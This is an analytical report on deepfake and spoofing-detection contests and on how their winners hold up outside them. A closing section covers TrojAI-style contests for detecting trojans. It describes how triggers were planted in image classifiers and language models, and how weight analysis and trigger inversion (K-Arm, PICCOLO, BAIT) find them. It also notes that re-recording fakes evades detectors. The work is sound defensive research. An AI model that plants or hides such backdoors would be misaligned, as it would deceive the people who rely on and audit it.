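The 2019 results fit this. Each team had to submit a primary entry, which could be an ensemble, and one of the single detectors inside it. For synthetic and converted speech, the best ensemble had a tandem cost of 0.069, close to the 0.063 of a perfect detector, and the best single detector had 0.156. The winning team's single detector did not make the top five. For replayed speech, ensembles barely helped: the best had a tandem cost of 0.144, against 0.147 for the best single detector. *ASVspoof 2019* attributes this to a lack of variety within each team's ensemble. The organisers combined the two best single detectors for replay, which came from different teams, and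 beat the winning ensemble, though they used the test labels to set the weights.

Adding detectors can also make an entry worse. In 2017 Lavrentyeva and colleagues submitted two ensembles, one of three detectors and one of seven. The larger ensemble had a lower error rate on the development data (2.6% against 4.0%) but a higher one on the test data (7.6% against 6.7%). Another team combined 18 detectors and came third with an error rate of 14.0%.

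Anyone who deploys an ensemble has to run every clip through every detector in it. The winner of the speaker verification track in ASVspoof 5 used twelve spoofing detectors beside a single verification system, and the ranking measure did not include the computing required. *Audio Anti-Spoofing Detection* (Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang, 2024) lists what single detectors later achieved on the 2019 test. One network with 135,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had an EER of 1.35%, which would have put it second among the 2019 ensembles by that measure. A detector built on a pretrained model with 317 million parameters reached 0.31%, but another team using the same kind of model got 1.28%. All these researchers worked after the test labels were public, which gave them an advantage. Even so, the small network's result suggests that much of the computing in a winning ensemble goes toward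 lowering the EER by the last percentage point.

The hardest attack in 2019 was a voice conversion method. Against it, the best single detector had a tandem cost of 0.99, almost the same as having no detector. The winning ensemble's cost was 0.44, and a perfect detector's would have been 0.42. A forger needs only one attack that works, so an ensemble that catches an attack the best single detector misses may be worth the added complexity.

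### Baselines, attacks and source recordings

The organisers' baseline code also influenced what teams built. For 2017 they supplied a detector that used constant-Q cepstral coefficients, a feature with finer frequency detail for low-pitched sounds and finer timing for high-pitched ones. They chose this feature because it had given the best results on the 2015 data, with an error 72% below the 2015 winner's. Five of the top ten teams in 2017 used it, and nine used the same type of statistical classifier as the baseline somewhere in their entry.

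But the feature had worked well on synthetic speech, and the new task was to detect replay. Lavrentyeva and colleagues tried their network on both kinds of spectrogram. On the development data, the constant-Q version had an EER of 4.8%, close to the ordinary version's 4.5%. On the test data, its EER was 16.5%, against 7.3% for the ordinary version, a gap that a team relying on the baseline and the development data would have had no reason to expect.

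The same group benefited from reusing a baseline in 2019. They kept its features, replaced its statistical classifier with their light network, and had the best single detector for synthetic and converted speech. Their ensemble, which came second, included the baseline itself. By 2021 the organisers were supplying a light network as one of their baselines, and the winner of that year's telephone task also used a light network. In ASVspoof 5, three of the top five teams in the closed condition of the detection track used AASIST, a baseline network. Baselines also shape research between contests. Every experiment in *Spoofing Attack Detection using the Non-linear Fusion of Sub-band Classifiers* (2020) started from the simpler baseline in *ASVspoof 2019*.

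Entrants also concentrate on the forgeries they are given. In the closed condition of ASVspoof 5, the hardest attack was MaryTTS, old open-source software that joins pieces of recorded speech. Detectors trained on newer forgeries did well on modern voice cloning but missed MaryTTS. It had also been among the hidden attacks of 2015, when phase-based detectors had particular trouble with it. Nine years later, entrants still could not build a detector that reliably caught it using only the closed training data, though teams with pretrained models caught it easily.

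Every ASVspoof edition has used English speech, so the ranking gave teams no reason to test other languages. Until 2021, the synthetic-speech tasks also used a single collection of recordings of people reading sentences in a quiet studio. That year the organisers added genuine speech from two other collections to the deepfake test. The winner's detector had partly learned what the studio collection sounds like, so its EER was 0.6% when the genuine clips came from that collection and 23.4% when they came from one of the new ones.

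### Did the rankings make detectors alike?

After the fifth edition, Wang and colleagues warned that the leading entries were becoming more alike in their core designs, though augmentation and the ways of combining detectors still varied widely. The predominant choice, they noted, was a spectrogram paired with ResNet, a standard image network. They suggested that innovation in network design may be reaching a bottleneck.

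Their own table of leading entries supports only part of this. In the open condition of the detection track, three of the top five teams used wav2vec 2.0 and two used WavLM, so the first stage had indeed converged. The teams' classifiers ranged from a plain small network to several kinds of network that treat parts of the clip as connected points in a graph. The pairing of spectrogram and ResNet appears mostly in the speaker verification half of the combined systems, which recognises a voice rather than detecting a fake.

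A leaderboard probably encourages entrants to converge on similar systems. A team with a few weeks and a few submissions a day can be fairly sure that another augmentation or ensemble member will improve its score. A new kind of network usually starts out worse than a well-tuned old one, and may stay worse until after the deadline. That would produce the pattern Wang and colleagues describe. Entrants have also copied from earlier contests. The winners of a later video contest chose EfficientNet because it "was proven effective" in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, according to *DeeperForensics Challenge 2020 on Real-World Face Forgery Detection* (2021), and two of the top three teams used it.

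The rankings probably didn't cause the biggest change, the move to pretrained speech models, because researchers outside the contest had made these models the norm before ASVspoof's rules allowed them. Liu and colleagues list later results on the 2021 deepfake test, where the contest winner had an EER of 15.6%. A detector with a pretrained model, which the rules would have barred, reached 2.9%. No design that entrants developed under the closed rules brought a gain of that size. The pretrained models came from general speech research, just as EfficientNet and ResNet came from work on photographs, and researchers in many fields adopted them without the incentive of a spoofing contest.

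The contests probably sped up the spread of designs that would have spread anyway. Entrants may have built similar detectors because those designs work. We cannot tell from the rankings, because they don't show how a neglected approach would have done with the same effort. Convergence is risky either way, since detectors that share a pretrained model may share its weaknesses, and a forger who finds one weakness could get past many detectors.

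The contests also deserve credit for making such comparisons possible, since nobody could have compared 15.6% with 2.9% without the public 2021 test data. Participation grew from 16 teams in the first ASVspoof to 49 in the second and 62 in the third, but has since slipped to 54 and then 53. Understanding grew more slowly, and the 2019 organisers wrote that they had learned "surprisingly little" about the cues that separate real speech from fake, and that some results were reportedly impossible to reproduce.

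### Rules that widen the range

The evidence is strongest for ranking single detectors separately. In 2019, that ranking showed that two of the top five single detectors for synthetic and converted speech used the old statistical classifiers with standard features. Their tandem cost was 0.194, against 0.156 for the best neural network. All five leading ensembles in the main ranking contained neural networks, so a reader of that ranking alone would have concluded that the older methods were no longer competitive.

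Limits on computing affect what entrants build only if they are tight. The 90-hour limit in the Deepfake Detection Challenge left ample room for ensembles of six or seven networks. An organiser who wants detectors that need little computing should base the limit on how much a user can spare for each clip, or publish a second ranking by model size. Smaller detectors need not be much less accurate. The winners of the DeeperForensics contest combined three of the smallest versions of EfficientNet, and their entry was also the fastest of the leading ones.

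An organiser could also reward different approaches directly, with a prize for the entry that lowers the error most when its scores are averaged with the winner's. The 2019 replay experiment showed that two detectors from different teams can together outperform either team's full ensemble. The weights for the average should come from the development data to keep the comparison fair. The prize would give a team with an unusual method a reason to enter, even if that method ranks fifteenth alone.

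Less evidence supports prizes for analysis. The Deepfake Detection Challenge chose its winners by log loss alone, so a team gained nothing by explaining why its detector worked. Researchers found the runs of zeros and the missing pauses in the ASVspoof data through separate studies, after the rankings were out. The 2019 organisers proposed an easier step, requiring entrants to submit the scores of every detector in an ensemble along with the weights. Other researchers could then work out which detectors had contributed and which had only added computation.

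## Testing the winners outside the contest

Contests rank detectors on material the organiser chose, but anyone who wants to use a winning detector needs to know how well it works on other material. Since 2019, several organisers and outside researchers have tested this, and error rates nearly always rose, often several-fold.

### Two percentages from the Deepfake Detection Challenge

Meta reported that the best model in its Deepfake Detection Challenge was 82.56% accurate on the public test videos, and the best model on 10,000 unseen videos was 65.18% accurate. These were different entries, so the 17-point gap does not show how much accuracy a single detector lost. The 65.18% is for Selim Seferbekov's model, which had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and Meta did not publish that model's accuracy on the public videos.

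The 65.18% is also almost certainly not an accuracy in the ordinary sense. Seferbekov's log loss was 0.42798. Since e^(−0.42798) = 0.6518, Meta seems to have converted the log loss into a percentage:

"accuracy" = e^(−log loss)

The winner's percentage score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.65 on every video would score 65%, even though it classified every video correctly. So the share of videos that the winner got right remains unknown. The percentage is just the log loss in another form, so nobody can combine the two to work out how confident the winner's mistakes were.

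Dolhansky and colleagues published separate log losses for the two halves of the unseen test, and the same conversion works for these. Seferbekov's program gets 82.0% on the videos made for the contest, which is close to the best public score, and 51.7% on the internet videos. The internet videos account for nearly all of the apparent fall.

The other four winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard. Meta took this as a sign of how hard it is to generalise, but the small margins between teams also contributed. Only 0.024 of log loss separated first place from tenth in the final ranking, so a slight change could move a team many places. The order could be steadier lower down, where Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias dropped one place although their log loss rose from 0.44 to 0.56. Dolhansky and colleagues found that entries which did well on the contest's videos tended to do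 well on the internet videos. The public leaderboard could be used to tell good detectors from poor ones, but it was a poor predictor of which good detector would win.

Dolhansky and colleagues conclude that a detector trained only on their data can generalise to real deepfakes. Their best evidence comes from the videos rated most likely to be fake. With the threshold set so that Seferbekov's program caught a tenth of the fake internet videos, 98% of the videos it flagged were fake. If half of the internet videos were fake, it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the genuine ones. On a platform with 100 fakes among 100,000 uploads, the same program would catch ten fakes and flag about 200 genuine videos. Human reviewers could check that many videos, but a platform could not delete videos just because the program flagged them.

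### Simulated and real replay

Replay attacks are expensive to record, because somebody has to carry loudspeakers and microphones from room to room. For the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, the organisers simulated them instead. Their software calculated how sound would reflect in rooms of various sizes and how a loudspeaker would distort it, and added no background noise. They also hid some real recordings from three rooms in the test set, 540 genuine clips and 2,160 replayed ones, and left them out of the ranking. *ASVspoof 2019* gives both sets of results:

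| Detector | EER, simulated replay | EER, real replay |
|---|---|---|
| Winning ensemble (T28) | 0.39% | 30.74% |
| The same team's single detector | 0.52% | 19.68% |
| Second-placed ensemble (T45) | 0.54% | 20.02% |
| Baseline, constant-Q features | 11.04% | 12.73% |
| Baseline, ordinary cepstral features | 13.54% | 29.44% |

The constant-Q baseline had a far higher equal error rate (EER) than the leading entries on simulated replay, but a lower one than any of them on real replay. When the winning team added two detectors to its best one, its EER fell by 0.13 points on the simulated clips but rose by 11 points on the real ones. The organisers suspected that background noise caused the discrepancy, because simulated and real results agreed better for the quieter rooms, but they could not rule out that teams had fitted their detectors to the simulation.

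In 2021 the organisers recorded the whole replay test in nine real rooms, while entrants still trained on the simulated data from 2019. This time the hidden set was simulated, using acoustic measurements of the same rooms and microphones. Liu and colleagues report that the ten leading entries did much worse on it than on the real recordings. Four of them had a tandem cost above 0.99, about the same as having no detector. Simulation had greatly overstated the performance of the 2019 entries but understated that of the 2021 entries, so the direction of its error can't be predicted.

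### Unfamiliar voices in the 2021 deepfake task

In the 2021 deepfake task, teams could check their progress on a small hidden set before the final test. On that set, 23 of the 33 entries had an EER below 10%, and the best was below 1%. On the final test, every entry had an EER above 15%.

The final test differed in several ways at once. It had more kinds of compression, fakes from more than 100 algorithms, and the two new collections of genuine speech, which came from voice conversion contests in 2018 and 2020. To find out which change had done the damage, Liu and colleagues recalculated the EERs with the genuine clips and the fakes drawn from chosen sources:

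| Genuine clips from | Fakes from | Winner's EER | Runner-up's EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar studio collection | Familiar collection | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Familiar studio collection | The two new collections | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| New 2020 collection | All sources | 17.0% | 19.8% |
| New 2018 collection | All sources | 23.4% | 27.6% |

The detectors had almost no trouble telling familiar genuine clips from fakes, even when the fakes were made by unfamiliar algorithms from unfamiliar recordings. The errors came from genuine recordings that did not resemble the training data. The detectors gave fakes similar scores whatever their source, but they scored the new genuine clips lower than familiar ones, and these scores overlapped with those for the fakes. Part of the cause was probably that the detectors used silence as a shortcut, since the share of silence in a clip could alone distinguish familiar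 genuine speech from new genuine speech with an EER of 12% to 14%.

### The leaders of ASVspoof 5 on five other datasets

In the follow-up to the fifth edition, Wang and colleagues had four of the top five teams in the open condition of the detection track score other data. The winner, T45, was not among them. Each team scored 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake clips from each of six datasets. Five of the datasets came from ASVspoof. The sixth, In-the-Wild, contains real and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians, collected from social networks and video platforms.

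| Test data | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

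No team was consistently ahead on data from outside the contest, and only one of the twenty EERs was below 10%. That result was from T43, which had come last of the four in the contest. T43 did best on the celebrity clips but worst on the 2019 data and the telephone data.

Newer forgery methods, the usual explanation for such losses, cannot be the cause here because most of this material is older than the contest. The 2019 winner, trained on matching data, had an EER of 0.2% on the 2019 test. Five years later, leading detectors built on much larger models had EERs of 16% to 27% on fakes of the same generation.

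### Invented identity cards and real ones

DeepID, the 2025 contest on forged identity documents, included an outside test in its ranking. Teams trained on scans of printed cards for invented people. The organisers then tested the programs on more of these cards and on 20,000 images from a private collection of real documents, supplied by the company PXL Vision, with some of the images altered. Korshunov and colleagues report F1 scores:

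| Entry | Invented cards | Real documents | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight (1st) | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode (2nd) | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| UAM-Biometrics (4th) | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| Baseline | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

UAM-Biometrics had the best result on the real documents, although it did worse than the baseline on the invented cards. UAM-Biometrics and the baseline both use TruFor, a published forgery detector. The team fine-tuned TruFor on the contest data, with a penalty for moving its internal representation too far from the original's, so that it would keep what it had learned from other forgeries. The company Incode had already trained its own models on about 100,000 images of identity documents, which may explain why its performance dropped less than Sunlight's.

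Sunlight won when the real documents carried 70% of the weight, and it would have won at any weight up to about 78%. UAM-Biometrics would have needed a weight above about 82% to win. A weighted average was therefore a poor way to reward generalisation, even with most of the weight on the outside test. Somebody choosing a detector for real documents should look only at the second column.

No entry did better than chance on one set of forgeries. To make them, the organisers fine-tuned a text generator on the private documents, used it to change one field, such as a date of birth, and blended the edges into the background.

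### Compressed, disguised and re-recorded speech

In the SAFE contest of 2025, entrants received no training data and had to submit finished programs. The organisers used the same genuine clips in all three tasks and changed only the fakes. They left the fakes unaltered in the first task, processed them in the second (by compression or resampling, for example), and disguised them in the third by adding car noise or echo, or by re-recording them from a loudspeaker. Trapeznikov and colleagues report that the leading team, from the Politecnico di Milano, caught 79% of the unaltered fakes, 67% of the processed ones and 39% of the disguised ones. It accepted 92% to 95% of the genuine clips across the three tasks.

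These figures are hard to interpret because only the fakes were processed, so a detector could catch them just by flagging compressed audio. One other team caught 84% of the processed fakes and 77% of the raw ones, while accepting the same 71% of genuine clips. The Milan team's losses may therefore understate the problem.

In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues tested whether re-recording can hide the signs of synthesis, whereas earlier replay contests tested whether systems could detect the re-recording itself. They played both genuine and fake clips aloud and recorded them again, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The resulting dataset, ReplayDF, contains 132.5 hours of speech in six languages.

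Re-recording a fake clip can often get it past a detector. The researchers trained one detector, which combines the pretrained model wav2vec 2.0 with the AASIST network, separately on each of five datasets. The best version's EER rose from 4.7% on the original clips to 18.2% on the re-recorded ones. The EER of the version trained on ASVspoof 5 rose from 12.5% to 34.8%. The best version lost accuracy only on fakes. It still accepted 98% of genuine clips after re-recording, but the share of fakes it caught from one voice-cloning system, XTTS v2, fell from 100% to 59%.

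The damage from re-recording seems to come from the way loudspeakers, rooms and microphones filter the sound. Background noise does not explain it, because when Müller and colleagues added noise to the original clips without re-recording them, the share of fakes caught changed by no more than about three percentage points. The ASVspoof organisers' suspicion about noise in 2019 could still be right, because their entrants were looking for signs of replay rather than synthesis.

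### Social media and daily use

All the fakes in ReplayDF, and most of those in the contests, came from researchers. To find out what fakes people encounter online, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites for *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. Social media users had flagged this material as possibly fake or submitted it to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service.

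The tests covered published detectors with freely available code, including RawNet2 and AASIST, the two baselines in the detection track of ASVspoof 5. These detectors had AUROCs close to 100% on the datasets in their original papers. On the new material, AUROC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, and no detector exceeded 58%. The best commercial detectors did better, but not as well as trained human analysts.

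These figures probably exaggerate how badly the detectors would do on ordinary uploads, because journalists and fact-checkers used the service first, and people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves. But Chandra and colleagues also made the test easier by dropping items that their analysts could not label and by excluding from each detector's results any files it failed to process.

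The labels are also less certain than in a contest whose organisers made the fakes. When a team leader checked a tenth of the labels, 7% to 9% of those checked changed, mostly between a definite answer and "unknown". If analysts couldn't trace an audio clip's source, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. This rule favours commercial detectors in the audio results.

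This dataset is about the closest thing in the contest literature to evidence from daily use. The organisers of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, ASVspoof, DeepID and SAFE report no error rates from a platform, bank or newsroom that adopted a winning detector. IQT Labs planned to put its own entry and the five winners of the Deepfake Detection Challenge into a tool called FakeFinder, with a web application and an interface for other software. The article by Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias, who work at the lab, explains how to use the tool but reports no results from users. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, but their contracts required them to anonymise the results, so a newsroom cannot use the results to choose a product.

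Such evidence would be hard to collect even if everyone cooperated. A bank can check the calls its detector flags, but a forged call that gets through looks like any other until a customer complains. To estimate how many forgeries the detector misses, the bank would have to investigate a random sample of accepted calls, and if forgeries are rare, it would need a very large sample to find any.

### Which change does the damage

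Evidence is mixed on whether new generators are the main reason detectors do worse outside the contest. They made little difference in the 2021 deepfake task. In 2019, the leading ensembles did about as well on fakes from new algorithms as on fakes from familiar ones, and the attack they found hardest to detect shared a component with the training attacks. Similarly, in the closed condition of ASVspoof 5, the old MaryTTS software was the hardest attack to detect and two recent voice-cloning systems were the easiest.

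The leading SAFE entry had an average balanced accuracy of about 91% on the generators behind the public leaderboard and about 82% on the rest. All entrants failed on DeepID's fine-tuned text. Detection seems to depend more on how much a new generator's traces differ from familiar ones than on how recent the generator is.

There is stronger evidence that new recording conditions hurt detectors. They account for most of the drop in performance in the 2021 deepfake task. In DeepID, some of the forgeries on real documents were made with the same software as the forgeries in the training set, and detectors still did worse on them. Korshunov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the move from clean scans to photographs taken with a hand-held camera.

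Ordinary compression did less harm in ASVspoof. In 2021, sending clips over telephone systems or compressing them for the web raised error rates only modestly on average, although some attacks became much harder to catch. For one voice conversion method, the typical tandem cost rose from about 0.4 on clean audio to over 0.8 after a call through the public telephone network. Neural codecs did more harm. In the closed condition of ASVspoof 5, the best and second-best minDCF on clips processed by a neural codec were 0.35 and 0.55, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 on the whole test. Teams with pretrained models did better on these clips, and the top three in the open condition stayed below 0.2.

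Shifted thresholds cause a loss of accuracy that EER does not measure. ReplayDF has equal numbers of genuine and fake clips, which allows a rough estimate of this loss. The detector trained on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 12.5% on the original clips, so with the right threshold it would have classified 87.5% of them correctly. With the threshold it actually used, it classified 67.6% correctly, about 20 points lower. Re-recording the clips reduced the achievable accuracy to about 65% and the actual accuracy to 53%.

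### What retraining recovers

Developers can reply that nobody would deploy a detector trained on one old dataset. They would retrain it on newer and more varied data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a single detector, a pretrained model with a small classifier, on different combinations of ASVspoof training sets. They then tested each version on 14 datasets. These are some of the EERs:

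| Test data | Trained on 2019 | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | Trained on 2015 and ASVspoof 5 | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 10.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 4.6% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 8.9% | 10.2% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| Codecfake (speech from neural codecs) | 34.1% | 21.7% | 25.9% | 25.1% |
| Sonar | 33.0% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 25.6% |
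| Average of all 14 | 17.0% | 11.7% | 11.0% | 11.7% |

Replacing the 2019 training data with ASVspoof 5 data cut the error rate on the celebrity clips by three-quarters and the average error rate by nearly a third. Adding more old data to ASVspoof 5 helped on some test sets and hurt on others, but barely changed the average. Even the best combination had an EER above 25% on speech from neural codecs.

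On ASVspoof 5 itself, the plain detector trained only on that edition's data did much worse than the four contest teams, with an EER of 10.6% against their 3.3% to 4.3%. But it beat all four teams on the four outside datasets that both tests included. On the celebrity clips, for example, its EER was 2.5% against their 6.9% to 14.7%. The comparison is rough, because the teams scored only samples of each dataset and may have started from different pretrained models. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if some of the work that raised a team's rank had fitted its detectors more closely to the contest's data.

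Müller and colleagues tried a more targeted fix. They measured how each of their recording set-ups altered sound and applied the same alterations to the training clips. The EER fell from 18.2% to 11.0% on re-recorded speech and from 4.7% to 2.2% on the original clips. This reversed about half of the increase in error caused by re-recording, but the conditions were favourable. The training clips simulated the same rooms and devices used in the test, and a defender will not have measurements of a forger's room and equipment.

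Chandra and colleagues retrained the published detectors on 60% of their social media material and tested them on the rest. Retraining also improved the results here, but the training and test items again came from the same collection and the same year.

Retraining can therefore protect against conditions that a developer can anticipate and collect examples of. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, blurred, rotated and mirrored videos were among the easiest altered videos to classify, probably because teams routinely alter their training images in those ways. Retraining cannot give the same protection against conditions that nobody has sampled yet, and a developer needs an outside test to find those conditions.

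### A protocol for testing winners

The contest rules, set before entries open, should require each leading team to hand over its working code in a sealed package, allow the organiser to run it again later, and state the threshold it would recommend to a user. The organiser can then take the following steps.

1. Run the leading entries, the baselines and one plain detector trained only on the contest's data. Without these last two, the organisers of ASVspoof 2019 would not have seen that the simpler method coped better with real replay.

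2. Collect genuine material from at least two new sources, and make fakes from it with both the contest's generators and new ones. Also run the new generators on the contest's original recordings. This gives four test sets:

| | Contest's generators | New generators |
|---|---|---|
| Contest's recordings | Reference | Effect of new forgeries |
| New recordings | Effect of new conditions | Both together |

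3. Pass copies of all four sets, genuine and fake alike, through the same telephone codec, web compression, neural codec and loudspeaker. Keep the untouched copies, so that each alteration has its own comparison.

4. Score every set twice, once at the threshold the team recommended and once at the best threshold for that set. The difference between the two results is the loss that recalibration could repair.

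5. Use enough clips. With 3,000 clips in a class and an error rate of 10%, chance alone moves the result by about one point either way. With 300 clips it moves it by more than three. Many clips from the same speaker count for less than the same number from different people.

6. Add a sample of material from real use, labelled by people who have not seen any detector's output. Publish how many items they could not label and how many files each program failed to process, and count those failures against the program.

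7. Retrain the leading entries on one of the new sources and test them on another. Testing on the source used for retraining would only show that a detector can learn a dataset.

8. Publish each result separately, next to the original ranking, without averaging them into a new one. Repeat the test every year with fresh fakes and the same sealed programs, so that users can see how quickly a detector ages.

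Most of the cost is in the second and sixth steps. An organiser who can afford only one extra test should pair new genuine recordings with fakes from the contest's own generators. That test needs no new generators, and unfamiliar genuine speech hurt detectors' performance the most in the 2021 deepfake task.

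## Running a trojan-detection contest

Each item in a trojan-detection contest is a trained neural network. The organiser has to train both the clean and the trojaned models, because nobody knows which models on the internet contain trojans. That makes test sets expensive and sometimes very small. If trojaned models go through a step that clean models skip, a detector can also learn to recognise that step rather than the trojan, which is similar to the problem that speech contests had with silence.

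The fullest records come from TrojAI, the US government programme, and from the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 and 2023.

### How TrojAI made and tested its models

The TrojAI test team trained its 19,264 models in rounds, from image classifiers in 2020 to language models with up to nine billion parameters in 2024. To plant a trojan in an image classifier, the team pasted a small coloured polygon onto some traffic signs of a chosen class in the training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures. The network then misclassified any sign of that class that carried the polygon. The team also put polygons on other signs and left their labels correct, so that the polygon alone would not trigger the trojan. Later triggers included a colour filter over the whole picture and a patch that stopped an object detector from detecting the zebra it was placed on.

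The team released only models that met its accuracy targets. It had another 28,235 left over, which either missed the targets or were more than it needed. Reese and colleagues estimate that training a simple image classifier takes 5 to 10 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, the 1,583 models released for the February 2021 round would have taken about 8,000 to 16,000 hours.

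In most rounds the organisers published a training set and kept a test set and a holdout set secret. Contestants packed each detector into a container, a single file that holds a program with all the software it needs. The organisers ran it on a virtual machine with one graphics processor and no network connection. A team could submit about every 12 hours, and could first check for crashes by running its detector on a few public models on a separate server. Time limits ruled out some methods. In the first object-detection round a detector had ten minutes per model, while existing scanners needed about 50 hours on average.

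The early rounds came with about 1,000 labelled training models. Later rounds had fewer, in some cases just one clean model and one trojaned model, because a real buyer would have few examples to learn from.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Two methods were the most successful. One, *weight analysis*, computes summary numbers for the parameters in each layer of a network, such as the largest weight, the mean and the spread. An ordinary classifier then learns from labelled models which numbers indicate a trojan. This can work because, if a trigger sends every kind of picture to one class, a much wider range of features must count as evidence for that class. In the last layer of an image classifier, the weights leading to that class then tend to have a larger sum than those leading to any other class. A team from UC San Diego built a detector that tests for one such outlier.

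The method in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* uses the weights directly. With x for the list of a model's weights, it computes:

P(trojaned) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Training sets the multipliers w and the constant b. Because a model may have millions of weights, the method keeps only the 1,000 that best separate clean from trojaned models.

One obstacle is that the units in a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two units along with their connections rearranges the weights without changing the network's behaviour. A given position has roughly the same role in every model if they all started from the same pretrained network, but not if each started from random weights. In the random case, the method can sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them. Sorting raised AUROC from 54% to 87% on digit classifiers from the 2022 challenge, which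 started from random weights. It lowered AUROC from 100% to 80% on one of TrojAI's image classifier designs, where the models started from a pretrained network.

*Trigger inversion* starts from the network's behaviour. For each class, the program gradually adjusts a patch until adding it to clean pictures makes the network assign them all to that class. If a very small patch is enough for one class but not for the rest, that patch is probably a planted trigger. Searching every class is slow, so K-Arm, a Purdue University program, spends a few steps on one class at a time and returns mostly to classes whose patch is already small or shrinking fast. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99%.

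Text is harder to search because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Another Purdue program, PICCOLO, replaces the unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and these probabilities can change gradually. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words with the highest probabilities. For language models, the team looked for the planted response instead of the trigger. Its program BAIT tries each entry in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model continues with the same words whatever the prompt. BAIT won both of TrojAI's language-model detection rounds.

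These are the best AUROCs that Reese and colleagues list for each method in four rounds:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 96% | 96% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 99% | 86% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 75% | 93% |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 100% |

Weight analysis probably did worse in the 2023 object-detection round than in the 2022 one because the models were more varied. The 2022 round used two network designs and one dataset, so the test models closely resembled the labelled ones. The 2023 round mixed datasets and added another design, and the linear method did little better than chance (at most 56%).

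Weight analysis takes little compute. One program analyzed a whole round of malware classifiers in about ten minutes. Trigger inversion takes far more compute but produces a candidate trigger that a buyer can test, whereas weight analysis gives the buyer only a probability that the model contains a trojan. Reese and colleagues judge inversion to have been arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

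### Detectors on other rounds

The test team checked whether detectors had become too specialised by running the submissions from each of three image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. Many did badly. ARM-UCSD's detectors, built for the December round, did well on that round's models and poorly on the others. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's detectors generalised better with each round, and its last submissions did well on the February and August models and passably on the December ones.

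All three rounds involved classifying pictures, so the losses came from changes in the triggers and networks rather than from a new kind of task. Each team had to do substantial new work to move a method from pictures to text. A detector that the research institute SRI built for game-playing agents did better. It measures how strongly each part of what an agent sees affects its next action. Its AUROC was 99% in one grid world with deadly lava squares and 98%, without retuning, in another where the lava was placed at random.

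The test team also checked whether detectors had overfit to the hidden models, which repeated submissions make possible. In the February 2021 round, many detectors did better on the public training models than on the hidden ones, but their results on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set. This is consistent with evidence from Kaggle that leaderboard leakage does little harm in ordinary use. The check covers only one round, with 288 models in each hidden set.

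Keeping the submitted programs let the test team combine detectors from three teams for the December 2020 round. The combination got a cross-entropy of about 0.15 on the holdout models, about 0.08 better than the best combination of detectors from any single team. A buyer who can afford to run several teams' programs would do better with them than with the winner's alone.

### Why TrojAI changed its measure

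TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy and counted a round as beaten at 0.345, half the 0.69 that a program gets by always answering 0.5. As in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the scoring heavily penalised confident mistakes. In the August 2020 round, a detector from Indiana University had an AUROC of 71% but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score for always answering 0.5. Teams spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities, partly by pulling them towards 0.5, when they could have been improving detection. The organisers therefore added AUROC and eventually made it the main measure.

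The drawback of switching to AUROC is that it measures how well a method ranks models, not how accurate its probabilities are. In the second round on game-playing agents, the linear method had an AUROC of 89% but a cross-entropy of 0.69, which is no better than giving every model a probability of 0.5. A buyer checking a single model has no others to rank it against and needs a threshold that works. TrojAI could have kept cross-entropy and recalibrated every team's probabilities itself, which would also have suited ASVspoof 5.

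### Clean models that look trojaned

A clean network can acquire something like a trojan by accident. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies buildings in aerial photographs and has learned to associate playing fields with schools. It may label a military base with a football pitch as a school, and an army that knew this could disguise a base by building a pitch. The TrojAI teams called such weaknesses *natural trojans*.

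Trigger inversion can also find these weaknesses, and false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. To study them, the test team picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean test models. In one text round, half of the 36 misclassified models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets in use.

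The misjudged models also tended to have had more *adversarial training*, in which a network is trained on inputs altered to fool it. The organisers had used this training to make clean models resist accidental triggers, but it may have made some of those models look suspicious. This is only a correlation, and many models with the same training were classified correctly.

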